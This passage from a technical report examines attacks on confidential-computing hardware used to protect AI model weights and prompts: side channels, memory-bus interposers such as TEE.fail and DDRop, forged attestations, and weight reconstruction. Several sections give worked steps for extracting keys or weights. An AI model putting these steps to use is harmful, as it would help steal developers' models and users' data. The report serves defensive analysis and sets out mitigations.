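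| TDXRay (2026) | Host's kernel or hypervisor | Users' prompts |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Register values and a disk key |

VMScape is the clearest recent case of an attack by an ordinary customer. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025), an article for the security company Kaspersky, describes how researchers at ETH Zurich used a single virtual machine to steal data that normally only the server's administrator can reach. The attack works on AMD processors up to Zen 5 and on Coffee Lake, an older Intel generation. It is one of the Spectre attacks, which make the processor mispredict which code will run next.

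This is serious for conventional virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine is less exposed because the host has no readable copy of its private memory to leak. The co-tenant might still find passwords or keys that help it take over the host, and could then try everything in the table.

A customer can also attack the TDX module, a small amount of code that every trust domain on the server shares. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-27572, that a malicious trust domain can exploit on its own. The trust domain trains the processor's branch predictors so that the module briefly reads past the end of a permitted range, then checks the cache to learn one bit of what the module read. Repeating this could leak the module's memory bit by bit, though the assessment doesn't describe the theft of another customer's data.

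The host is a much stronger attacker than a co-tenant. Wilke explains that controlling privileged software greatly reduces the noise in the classic cache attacks and adds channels that a co-tenant doesn't have. Most of the attacks on current confidential virtual machines described here depend on that control. Multi-tenancy is therefore a smaller part of the problem than the term "shared hardware" suggests, and the host could still attack if the other tenants were removed.

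### Defences and their costs

One defense is to write **code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets**. Hornetz and colleagues tested this for the tokenizer by storing its vocabulary in an oblivious map, a table that is accessed in the same pattern for every lookup. Signal uses similar structures to find contacts. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds. If each token took 10 microseconds, tokenizing a 1,000-token prompt would take a hundredth of a second, which few users would notice. The team expects very long prompts to need a more efficient method.

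All entries in the map must be the same size, so a smaller size saves time and memory but excludes long tokens. A 32-byte limit excludes 3,976 of Llama's tokens, but these made up only 0.0018 percent of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit excluded over 10 percent of the tokens in that text. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another oblivious tokenizer, based on a technique that hides which memory locations a program needs.

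A secret, random hash function would add less overhead. The attacker could no longer calculate which bucket holds which word, but the accesses would still depend on the text, so other attacks might remain possible.

**Disabling simultaneous multithreading** leaves one thread per core, so an attacker can't observe port contention from a second thread. It doesn't stop TDXRay, which can measure from other cores, or from the victim's own core after a page fault. Nor does it stop page traces or single-stepping, which don't need a second thread. The developer may still want this setting as a defence against StackWarp, and the performance loss should be small when GPUs do most of the computation.

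**Reserving cores or whole servers.** An operator that never puts two customers on the same core prevents them from spying on each other through that core's ports and inner caches, but they still share the outer cache and the memory controllers. Renting a whole server removes the other customers completely, though neither arrangement restricts the host. A customer who needs only 8 cores of a 64-core server has to pay for all 64. The example developer already rents all eight GPUs, so the extra cost should be small, but the contract should say that the operator won't rent out the remaining processor cores.

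Microcode and firmware fixes work well against transient execution attacks, which exploit particular processor flaws. The key broker can require the fixed microcode version, as it does for other attacks. Leaks through page traces and cache timing are harder to fix because they result from the host's normal operation. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that future processors include the encryption key number when they look up a cache line, or let a trust domain lock its memory layout for its whole lifetime. Both changes require new hardware or a new interface from Intel.

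**Watching for the attack.** TDXRay causes many extra page faults and cache misses, which the virtual machine can count itself. During the six-hour search for the vocabulary, inference ran about ten times slower, which a developer who monitors response times should notice. The second stage is harder to spot because the monitored tokenizer averaged 62 milliseconds per prompt with Llama and 346 with Gemma. Restarting the tokenizer every hour would force the attacker to search again, but the team describes faster ways to search, so the developer shouldn't depend on restarts alone.

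### Whose job is it?

Intel and AMD leave much of the protection against these leaks to their customers. AMD states that SEV-SNP does not protect against a hypervisor that monitors page accesses. Intel excludes side channels in shared processor hardware from TDX's threat model. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a reply to the attack, states that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidance on side channels.

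The technical claim is correct. The oblivious map shows that a tokenizer can be made safe with tolerable overhead. The division of labour is also reasonable for a cryptographic library, because its programmers know which values are secret and have little code to protect.

An ordinary inference server, by contrast, contains not only the tokenizer but also an operating system kernel, network software, a program that parses requests, and a step that turns the model's output back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expect that their method could also be extended to the answers. In all these components the secret is the user's text, which affects nearly everything the software does. Wilke concludes that rewriting all the software in a virtual machine as constant-time code is infeasible. Confidential virtual machines appeal to customers because they can move existing software into them unchanged,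 but following Intel's advice would require changing that software.

Wilke reports that an attacker can make LUKS2, the usual disk encryption on Linux, use a decryption method that leaks the key through the cache. A developer who stored the weights on such a disk could therefore expose the key without making a programming mistake.

The weights are less exposed to side channels than the prompts are. Multiplying by a matrix normally involves reading all its weights in a fixed order, so the addresses reveal little about their values, and the GPU does this work in memory that the host can't reach. Their size also makes them slow to leak. At a thousand bytes per second, a side channel would need about 32 years to leak a terabyte, but only a fraction of a second to leak the 32-byte key.

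The developer should therefore concentrate on the small program that receives the key and decrypts the weights. It should use the processor's AES instructions, which need no lookup tables, reject any cipher the host proposes, and erase the key as soon as the weights are loaded. Intel's advice is practical for this kind of code. Following that advice doesn't stop Skyfall, which reads registers directly, so the broker also has to require the fixed microcode. To protect users' prompts, the developer can replace the tokenizer, but the rest of the software will still leak some information to a hostile host.

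## Guarding against someone who can touch the server

Firmware updates, ciphertext hiding and constant-time code all work inside the processor or the virtual machine. A server's main memory is outside the processor, in modules that plug into slots on the motherboard, so anyone who can open the case can put a device between a module and its slot.

### What the memory bus carries

The memory bus, the set of wires between the processor and the memory modules, carries read and write commands, the addresses they apply to, and the data. SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt only the data. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the unencrypted addresses let an attacker follow an enclave's memory accesses in detail. The attacker misses accesses to data already in the processor's caches, because those requests don't reach the bus.

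An interposer, a circuit board between the processor and a memory module, can do four things with this traffic:

- It can record addresses and ciphertext. The encryption is deterministic, so the attacker can tell when the same value returns to the same address.
- It can replay old ciphertext.
- It can redirect a request, so that the processor reads or writes a different location from the one it asked for.
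- It can drop a write, so that the old contents stay in place.

Researchers call a device passive if it only records and active if it changes the traffic. They have published five attacks on server memory since late 2024:

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Modules with an unprotected configuration chip | Redirects, without an interposer | $10 |
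| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects and replays | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Records | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 in parts |

DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the generation before it.

The interposer attacks also require control of the server's software. A technician with only physical access would collect little beyond ciphertext, but a cloud operator has both kinds of access. Two people can also divide the work. De Meulemeester and colleagues, who built DDRop, explain that the attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and does everything afterwards in software.

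### BadRAM and the module with a false size

Every memory module has a small configuration chip from which the processor reads the module's size. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham changed this information to make a module appear larger than it was.

If a memory module holds 64 gigabytes but reports 128, the processor will use addresses up to 128 gigabytes, and those in the upper half will lead to the same cells as those in the lower half. For example, the addresses at 10 and 74 gigabytes lead to the same cell. If a virtual machine owns the first address, the processor blocks the host from writing there but may treat the second as free memory. The host can then use the second address to overwrite the virtual machine's ciphertext or put back an old copy. The Reverse Map Table, which SEV-SNP uses to enforce page ownership, is also in ordinary memory,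 so the host can attack it the same way.

BadRAM doesn't always require physical access to the server. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an administrator could carry out the whole attack in software if the manufacturer left the configuration chip unlocked. Some manufacturers do this to support coloured lighting on modules for gaming computers. Compromised boot firmware could also allow the attack without physical access.

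AMD rated the flaw as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* and changed its firmware to check for overlapping addresses at startup. heise online's *BadRAM* reports that the attack mainly affects AMD's server processors. Intel's server SGX already checked for overlapping addresses within its protected range.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

A startup check for overlapping addresses doesn't catch overlaps that begin later. The Battering RAM interposer passes all traffic through unchanged while the server boots, and the attacker then turns on the redirection. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the attack could read and write the unencrypted contents of any SGX enclave and falsify the attestation of virtual machines under SEV-SNP.

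All SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so ciphertext from one enclave decrypts correctly for another that later occupies the same physical address. An attacker can replay a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave and read the data there.

WireTap is a passive attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. They recorded ciphertext, worked out which values it stood for, and recovered the keys that sign SGX attestations.

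Intel says both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4. A server with eight B200 GPUs would normally have DDR5, which is faster and uses a different command format that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. Newer memory seemed to be a defence for a few weeks in 2025.

### How TEE.fail read a signing key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues then recorded DDR5 traffic on a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 server. In their poster *TEE.fail*, they cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment and report that a hobbyist could record the traffic for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Their device could observe only one of the server's many memory channels. They used their control of the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel, force it out of the caches and pause the protected program at the right moments.

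The most valuable data was k, a secret number used to make signatures in ECDSA, a common digital signature scheme. The program picks a new k for each signature and multiplies a public point P on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first calculates a table of small multiples of P. It then works through k a few bits at a time and looks up the table entry that matches each group of bits. The order in which it looks up the entries reveals k, even though the entries themselves are public.

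Constant-time code hides this order from cache and page traces. However, the program still has to write the chosen entry to memory, and under deterministic encryption the same entry always produces the same ciphertext there. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and looked up each ciphertext that appeared on the bus.

In a toy example with two bits at a time, let k be 45, or 10 11 01 in binary:

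| Bits of k | Entry the program takes | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × P | 7C |
| 11 | 3 × P | E1 |
| 01 | 1 × P | 38 |

An observer whose dictionary contains these three ciphertexts can read the bits from top to bottom and get 45.

Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r × d) / k

Here z is a hash of the message and d is the private key. All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number, but the toy values are small enough to ignore this. Solving for the private key gives

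d = (s × k − z) / r

If z is 20, r is 10 and s is 2, then d is (2 × 45 − 20) / 10, which is 7. The researchers needed to watch only one signature to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine.

The stolen key was the provisioning certification key, which an Intel-written enclave on each server uses to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues took it from a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. They could use it to certify their own signing key and then sign any report they liked, on any computer.

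### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The stolen key also let the researchers defeat NVIDIA's attestation without tampering with a GPU. The key broker relies on the processor's report to show that an approved program collected the GPU reports. An attacker who forges the processor's report can therefore pass the broker's check with any genuine GPU report.

Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. Two applications built on it, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed all their checks while running without TEE protection.

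The same attack would work against the example developer's broker. The broker would receive evidence of an up-to-date Intel processor, the expected measurement and eight well-configured GPUs, and would send the weights' key to an ordinary computer. The computer's owner could then read the key from memory and decrypt a copy of the uploaded file.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclave wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker with an interposer can extract other keys too. The team also attacked the Secret Network, the blockchain that the SGX.Fail researchers had broken in 2022. They extracted a server's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging an attestation.

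On AMD's Zen 5, researchers recovered signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because that feature hides the ciphertext only from the hypervisor.

### How DDRop makes a write disappear

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice. The DDRop board is compact, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is also the first active interposer to work on DDR5.

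Redirection is impractical on DDR5, so De Meulemeester and colleagues found a way to make the memory module discard a write as faulty without alerting the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts normally, because none of these designs checks whether the data is current.

The team turned this into control over a TDX server by attacking the secure page tables, which only the TDX module may change:

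1. The attacker starts a trust domain of their own and prepares a page of memory. The page contains ciphertext that will decrypt, under that trust domain's key, into page-table entries of the attacker's choice.
2. The hypervisor gives this page to the TDX module as a new part of the trust domain's secure page tables.
3. The module writes empty entries over the old contents, as it does for every new table. The interposer drops these writes.
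4. The processor reads the page as a valid page table, so the attacker's entries take effect.

The trust domain can now reach any physical address in the server. The method works every time and doesn't depend on a bug in the victim's software.

### Switching on a victim's debug mode

An attacker who reaches the victim's memory still can't read it, because the processor encrypts and decrypts with the attacker's key, so the victim's data looks like noise. But the attacker can still damage that memory, which also holds the control structure containing the victim's debug flag.

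The attacker overwrites the part that contains the flag. When the TDX module later decrypts that part with the victim's key, the result is effectively random. The flag is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50 percent chance of setting it to 1, which switches debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 97 percent.

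Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor requests the victim's decrypted memory from the TDX module, then restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation still shows debug mode as off. The example developer's broker would not detect the attack, because it checked this machine at startup and nothing prompts it to check again.

### What survives cryptographic integrity

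In TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, data that the attacker writes with a different key doesn't have a valid tag under the victim's key, which prevents the attack on the victim's debug flag.

The mode doesn't prevent attackers from tampering with their own trust domain. Its control structure uses the attacker's own key, so the tags there remain valid. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to replace their trust domain's measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement.

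| Result on TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a victim's private memory | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Switching on a victim's debug mode | Demonstrated | Prevented |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own trust domain | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |

The last row matters most for model weights. The attacker can leave the developer's running server alone, start a malicious trust domain beside it, and have the broker send the key there. A list of approved chips would not prevent this, because the report comes from a genuine processor in the right data centre. In this respect DDRop is harder to counter than TEE.fail, which a thief would most easily use on a different computer.

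The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack can make a protected virtual machine keep using old data, but the team describes forged attestations and the debug attack only for TDX. Old data can still be dangerous, as CacheWarp's attack on a password check showed.

### The dispute over physical access

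Intel and AMD don't contest these findings, but they say the attacks fall outside what their products promise. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it won't issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. AMD says of TEE.fail that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It gave a similar answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

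Intel and AMD had published these limits years earlier, Intel in 2021 and AMD in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Intel also expects customers to check how well a platform is physically protected before relying on it.

The researchers reply that customers buy the technology as protection from the operator, who owns the hardware. When KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, it described the technology's purpose as shielding data "even from the cloud provider itself". De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker could get the few minutes of physical access needed: a dishonest technician or contractor, a board planted during delivery, or an order from the authorities. Even an honest operator with good physical security may have to obey such an order.

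Marketing supports the researchers' reading. Intel advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" through confidential computing and TDX Connect in its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*. IT-Online described Google's Gemini preview as protecting data from the infrastructure's operators, and NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against memory interposers as a goal. A customer who reads only these descriptions could easily conclude that the hardware keeps the operator out, but in their security bulletins the chip makers tell customers to rely on the operator's physical security.

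AMD has not applied its own threat model strictly. In December 2025 it released fixes for another attack that requires physical access, calling them "defense-in-depth" because the attack was outside the threat model. Shen and Qin describe its response to memory attacks as selective. The available cases suggest that AMD fixes physical attacks when firmware can stop them. Firmware can't fix memory encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine.

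The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who has an honest operator and fears an intruder in the operator's software, but it is much weaker for a customer who wants protection from the operator. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server, so the person with physical access is a stranger. A developer faces a similar problem when a hospital runs the developer's proprietary model in its own building. The hospital can keep the server in a locked room for years, and the developer may never see it.

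### Custody and inspection

Keeping attackers away from the server is the only current defense against all five attacks. An operator can lock and seal the racks, record who opens them, require two people for maintenance, and inspect the memory slots afterwards. Software can't replace this inspection because, according to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

An outage can be a sign of tampering. Technicians normally have to switch a server off to change its memory, so fitting an interposer would interrupt the model, which would then need its key again to restart. The example developer could have the broker withhold the key after an unplanned outage until someone has inspected the server.

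This wouldn't catch a board that was there from the start. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention modified memory modules swapped in during delivery, which may be harder to recognise than an extra board in a slot. The developer would need to inspect the modules on arrival, or buy them through a supplier it trusts.

A developer who fears the operator also can't leave the server in the operator's custody, because the operator's own guards and logs prove little. The developer could own the server and rent a locked cage for it, or have an independent company hold the keys and attend all maintenance. Either arrangement is less convenient than renting from a cloud.

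Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects began adopting proofs of location and lists of approved processors after TEE.fail. These measures make a stolen attestation key harder to use elsewhere, but they can't show whether someone has fitted an interposer to a listed server.

### Detecting an interposer at boot

The startup checks for overlapping addresses are the only detection of this kind that these attacks have tested. The checks stop BadRAM but miss Battering RAM, which starts redirecting addresses only after they have finished. Repeating the checks while the server runs might help, though an attacker who controls the switch could turn the redirection off during each one.

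A slower memory bus once looked like another sign of an attack, because TEE.fail's equipment required one and a virtual machine could measure the speed. DDRop runs at full speed, so that measurement would not reveal it. It also creates no overlapping addresses, so a check for them would find nothing even after the attack had begun.

### Changes to the hardware

Encryption with freshness would address the cause, but no current server processor with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP offers it.

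In a preprint, Peters, Alich and colleagues (2026) propose a lower-overhead improvement. It would store random numbers or counters in the part of memory that servers use for error correction, and mix them into the encryption. The same value would then produce different ciphertexts, which would defeat dictionaries like the one in TEE.fail. They estimate a performance overhead of about 2 percent.

Random numbers alone wouldn't stop DDRop. If the interposer drops a write, it drops the new random number along with the new data, and the old data still decrypts correctly with the old number. To detect the loss, the processor needs a record of the latest version in a place the attacker can't reach, as it had in the original SGX.

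Putting memory inside the processor's package would remove the slot that the interposer fits into. GPUs such as the B200 are already built this way, so an interposer can't reach the weights once they are in GPU memory. But the server's main processor still keeps its page tables, control structures and encryption keys in ordinary memory modules.

Those structures are small. At 8 bytes for each 4-kilobyte page, the lowest level of page tables for a terabyte of memory takes up about 2 gigabytes. A future processor could keep them in its package, or protect only them with a tree like the one in the first SGX, with a fraction of the overhead of protecting all its memory. This would block DDRop's attack on the page tables, but an interposer could still give programs old data from the rest of memory.

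## What an attacker must take to have the weights

The attacks described so far yield anything from a few bits of a key to a virtual machine's entire memory. The danger to the example developer's weights depends on how many bytes the attacker needs and how fast the attack delivers them.

### How long a leak takes

The weights make up 10<sup>12</sup> bytes and their key 32. Dividing by the speed of a leak gives these times:

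| Speed of the leak | The 32-byte key | The 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | about 32,000 years |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 0.03 seconds | about 32 years |
| 1 megabyte per second | almost at once | about 12 days |
| 10 gigabytes per second | almost at once | 100 seconds |

Researchers usually report how long they took to recover a particular secret rather than a speed in bytes per second, but some of their figures allow an estimate. In the cache tests on TDX by Hornetz and colleagues, the faster method found four bits of a key byte in 89 milliseconds, or about 5.6 bytes per second. Even if the same channel could leak weights, a terabyte would take about 5,600 years at that rate.

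Attacks that break the isolation are much faster. BREAKFAST took at most 25 milliseconds to open a virtual machine's memory to a device the host controlled. The paper doesn't report how fast the device could then copy data, but unprotected GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's tests each received about 52 gigabytes per second. At that speed, copying a terabyte would take less than 20 seconds.

The size of the weights therefore protects only against slow leaks, and only while the key and the attestation chain remain uncompromised and the attacker cannot get the encrypted file. For the example developer, the file is within reach from the start because the operator's staff can copy it from storage.

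To get the weights, an attacker can steal both the encrypted file and its key, have the key released to a machine posing as a trusted one, copy the weights in bulk from memory, or rebuild them from partial leaks.

### Stealing the key and the encrypted file

An attacker can steal the weights and the key that decrypts them from different places. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an attacker who breaks into a backup service and copies the weights, which are probably encrypted. The attacker then only needs to get the key, which is small, out of the main development server.

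They can also happen years apart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief stores the encrypted file until someone compromises the key service or finds a weakness in the encryption.

On the rented server, the key is most exposed while the program decrypts the weights. Skyfall took a disk-encryption key from a processor's registers, and CipherLeaks took private keys from constant-time code. If loading takes 12.5 seconds and the program then erases the key, a side channel must leak at least 2.6 bytes per second to reveal the whole key.

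A hostile host can get around this limit by giving the virtual machine less processor time, which makes loading take longer. It can also restart the server and collect more of the same key during the next load.

### Obtaining the key for a false machine

An attacker with a forged attestation report doesn't have to leak anything, because the key broker sends them the key. TEE.fail and Mior both made such forgeries possible. The attack takes the same effort for a small model as for a large one.

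An attacker can even obtain the decryption key with a genuine attestation report, in an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose the developer replaces its serving program because of a security flaw but leaves the old program's measurement on the broker's list. The attacker starts the old program on a fully updated machine, receives the key and exploits the flaw. Requiring minimum firmware versions doesn't help, because the flaw is in the serving program. The developer has to remove a program's measurement as soon as no server runs that program. If the broker accepts any program signed with a particular signing key, it also needs a list of retired versions to reject.

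The developer can detect this attack in the broker's log, where each key release should match one server start and an extra release is a warning. But by then the attacker has the key, and the developer can't use the log to detect a request made during an expected restart.

### Copying memory in bulk

If the isolation fails while the server is loading the model, the attacker can copy the weights from the virtual machine's memory. It would be easier, though, to take the key from the same memory and decrypt the stored file.

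After loading, the weights are mainly in GPU memory, so an attacker who can read only the server's main memory may find few of them unless the software has kept a copy. Operating systems keep copies of recently read files in spare memory, and full-disk encryption such as LUKS2 leaves those copies unencrypted. The developer can avoid this by decrypting the weights inside the serving program and clearing the memory afterwards.

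Several attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX also let the host write to protected memory. The host could then change the virtual machine's software to copy the weights back from the GPUs, since the virtual machine has the session keys for the encrypted connection. Copying the weights at the same speed as loading them would take 12.5 seconds.

The usual memory layout also helps the attacker. According to *CloakLM* (2026), PyTorch and vLLM, two common programs for running models, put weights in large, continuous regions of GPU memory. The weights stay there permanently, and the GPU reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* proposes splitting these regions into fragments and shuffling them, alongside confidential computing. This should hinder someone who gets a raw copy of the memory, but would probably do less against someone who controls the virtual machine, because the software there must be able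 to locate the fragments.

The attacker still has to get a terabyte of data out of the building. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow an intruder, but a hostile operator can carry the data out on a drive.

### Rebuilding the weights from partial leaks

A program that runs a model on the server's processor constantly writes intermediate results that depend on the weights, though it doesn't rewrite the weights themselves. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) exploited these writes under deterministic encryption by recording only whether each write to an address produced the same ciphertext as the one before it.

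Repeated ciphertexts are common because of functions like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a program multiplies the inputs 1 and 2 by a weight, applies ReLU and writes the two results to the same address. If the weight is 3, the program writes 3 and then 6, and the ciphertext changes. If the weight is −3, the program writes 0 both times, and the ciphertext repeats. The observer learns the weight's sign but can't distinguish −3 from −4.

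Yuan and colleagues used models of their own to train a neural network that converts a record of repeats into weights for a stand-in model, which performs the same task as the victim. They didn't try to recover the victim's individual weights because the leak is so incomplete. The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the victim outputs categories or numbers.

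The victims were seven kinds of image classifier and an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, which predicted stock prices. These are some of the results for images:

| Victim and task | Victim's accuracy | Stand-in's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95 percent | 86–89 percent |
| ResNet, small photographs, two classes | 90–95 percent | 78–82 percent |
| ResNet, photographs, ten classes | 90–95 percent | 68–73 percent |
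| The same, with 21 stand-ins voting | 90–95 percent | 91–94 percent |
| Vision Transformer, handwritten digits, two classes | 94–98 percent | 91–97 percent |

One run of the victim was enough with two classes, though random guessing would be right half the time. With ten classes, the attack needs at least ten runs because it builds a separate yes-or-no model for each class.

The Vision Transformer is the closest of these to a language model, since both are built around attention layers. But the researchers recovered only the weights in its attention layers and assumed the rest were public. They used real ciphertext for this model but simulated the recordings for the others because the tool they needed didn't yet work with the newest SEV-SNP firmware.

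An attacker who can also query the victim model can improve the stand-in by training it on the victim's answers. A stand-in trained this way reached the victim's accuracy with about 15 percent as many queries as the victim had training examples, while an attacker who started from scratch needed at least 80 percent as many.

*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) objects that HyperTheft works only on AMD processors because it reads ciphertext in software, and that bus probes require physical access and give noisy results. However, TEE.fail showed that such probes have become cheap.

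Park and colleagues recovered a model's architecture from an SGX enclave. They single-stepped the program, measured the delays and identified the layers with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy, depending on the software library. An attacker who already has the weights could use this attack to find out how to run them.

### Nobody has rebuilt a large language model this way

None of these experiments recovered the weights of a large language model. HyperTheft would be hard to scale to one because it builds a stand-in for each possible answer, and Llama 3.2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. The example server would also give a HyperTheft attacker little to observe, because its GPUs write nearly all intermediate results to their own memory.

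Attacks that recover exact weights also scale poorly. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that memory accesses in activation functions such as ReLU can reveal the hidden parameters of a network running in a TEE. It reports an improvement over earlier attacks that needed around 100 queries per parameter on simple classifiers. At 100 queries per parameter, the example model would require 10<sup>14</sup> queries, which would take more than three years at a million per second.

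Research on side channels in language models has mostly focused on users' data. *MoEcho* (2025) infers private information from which parts of a model are active, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to recover prompts and answers.

*Kraken* (2026) comes closer to extracting the weights. It reports electromagnetic leakage measured at a distance from a consumer GPU running a language model, but this experiment showed only that the leakage exists. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think.

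*Kraken* also points out that an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, two thin matrices with 16 numbers along their short side contain 524,288 numbers, or 0.2 percent of the number in the full matrix. At one byte per number and one kilobyte per second, they would leak in about nine minutes, while the full matrix would take three days. The example developer trained its model from scratch, so this shortcut doesn't apply.

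### Keeping a small secret in the TEE

Phones and many company servers have a processor with a TEE but no confidential GPU. Researchers have tried to protect models on such machines by dividing the work. In the basic approach, the TEE keeps the most sensitive weights and an ordinary GPU handles the rest (Li, Zhang et al., 2024).

Newer schemes disguise the weights and give them to the GPU, while the TEE keeps the secret needed to undo the disguise. TransLinkGuard, for example, shuffles the rows of a matrix. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, one such matrix takes up 112 megabytes and has 14,336 rows. The secret order of those rows fits in about 22 kilobytes. The attacker already has the disguised weights and needs only this order, so the size of the weights offers no protection.

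A matrix with three inputs and two outputs shows how the scheme works:

| Row | True matrix | Shuffled matrix on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1 | 7, 2 |
| 2 | 7, 2 | 9, 4 |
| 3 | 9, 4 | 5, 1 |

The TEE has to shuffle the inputs in the same way before it sends them to the GPU. To hide the order from observers, it first adds a mask of secret numbers. Suppose the input is (1, 0, 0) and the mask is (5, 10, 15):

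1. The TEE adds the mask to the input and gets (6, 10, 15).
2. It shuffles this into (10, 15, 6) and sends it to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies by the shuffled matrix: 10 × (7, 2) + 15 × (9, 4) + 6 × (5, 1) = (235, 86).
4. The TEE subtracts the mask's effect, (230, 85), and gets (5, 1), the correct result.

The mask's effect is the mask multiplied by the true matrix. If the TEE calculated this for every mask, it would do as much work as it had handed to the GPU. It can avoid this by calculating the effect of one secret vector, (1, 2, 3), in advance. That effect is (46, 17). For each input, the TEE then picks a random number, here 5, and multiplies both the vector and its effect by that number.

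### Solving for a reused mask

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so they can choose its inputs and see what it sends to the GPU.

In the small example, the attacker first submits (0, 0, 0). The TEE sends only a shuffled mask, for example (8, 12, 4). The attacker now knows that every shuffled mask is a multiple of (2, 3, 1).

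Next the attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and sees (10, 15, 6). One of these numbers includes the additional 1. Subtracting 1 from the third number leaves (10, 15, 5), which is 5 × (2, 3, 1). Subtracting 1 from either of the others doesn't leave a multiple of (2, 3, 1). The first input therefore goes to position 3, so the third row on the GPU is the first row of the true matrix. Repeating the test with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives the rest of the order.

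The researchers' version of TransLinkGuard combined ten secret vectors instead of one. Its masks still occupied only ten dimensions out of 14,336. From ten masks, the attacker can calculate a matrix Q whose columns span those dimensions, and then a filter

C = I − QQ<sup>T</sup>

where I is the identity matrix and Q<sup>T</sup> is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying by C turns every possible mask into zero and leaves a pattern that identifies the input's position. With fewer than ten masks the attack failed completely, and with ten it always succeeded.

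| Model | Rows in the secret order | Queries | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Working through the layers one after another, these times per layer add up to about 3.3 hours for the smallest model, which has 32 layers, and 8.8 days for the largest, which has 126. Each layer also has a second, shorter secret order, which adds a little time. The researchers ran the attack on a single processor thread and expect a parallel version to be much faster. The rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. Without the TEE, it ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

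These timings come from a simulation of the protocol, not a commercial product. Saini and colleagues also introduced the weakness, mask reuse, themselves. They claim that a practical version of TransLinkGuard for large models would have to reuse masks, not that the published design does.

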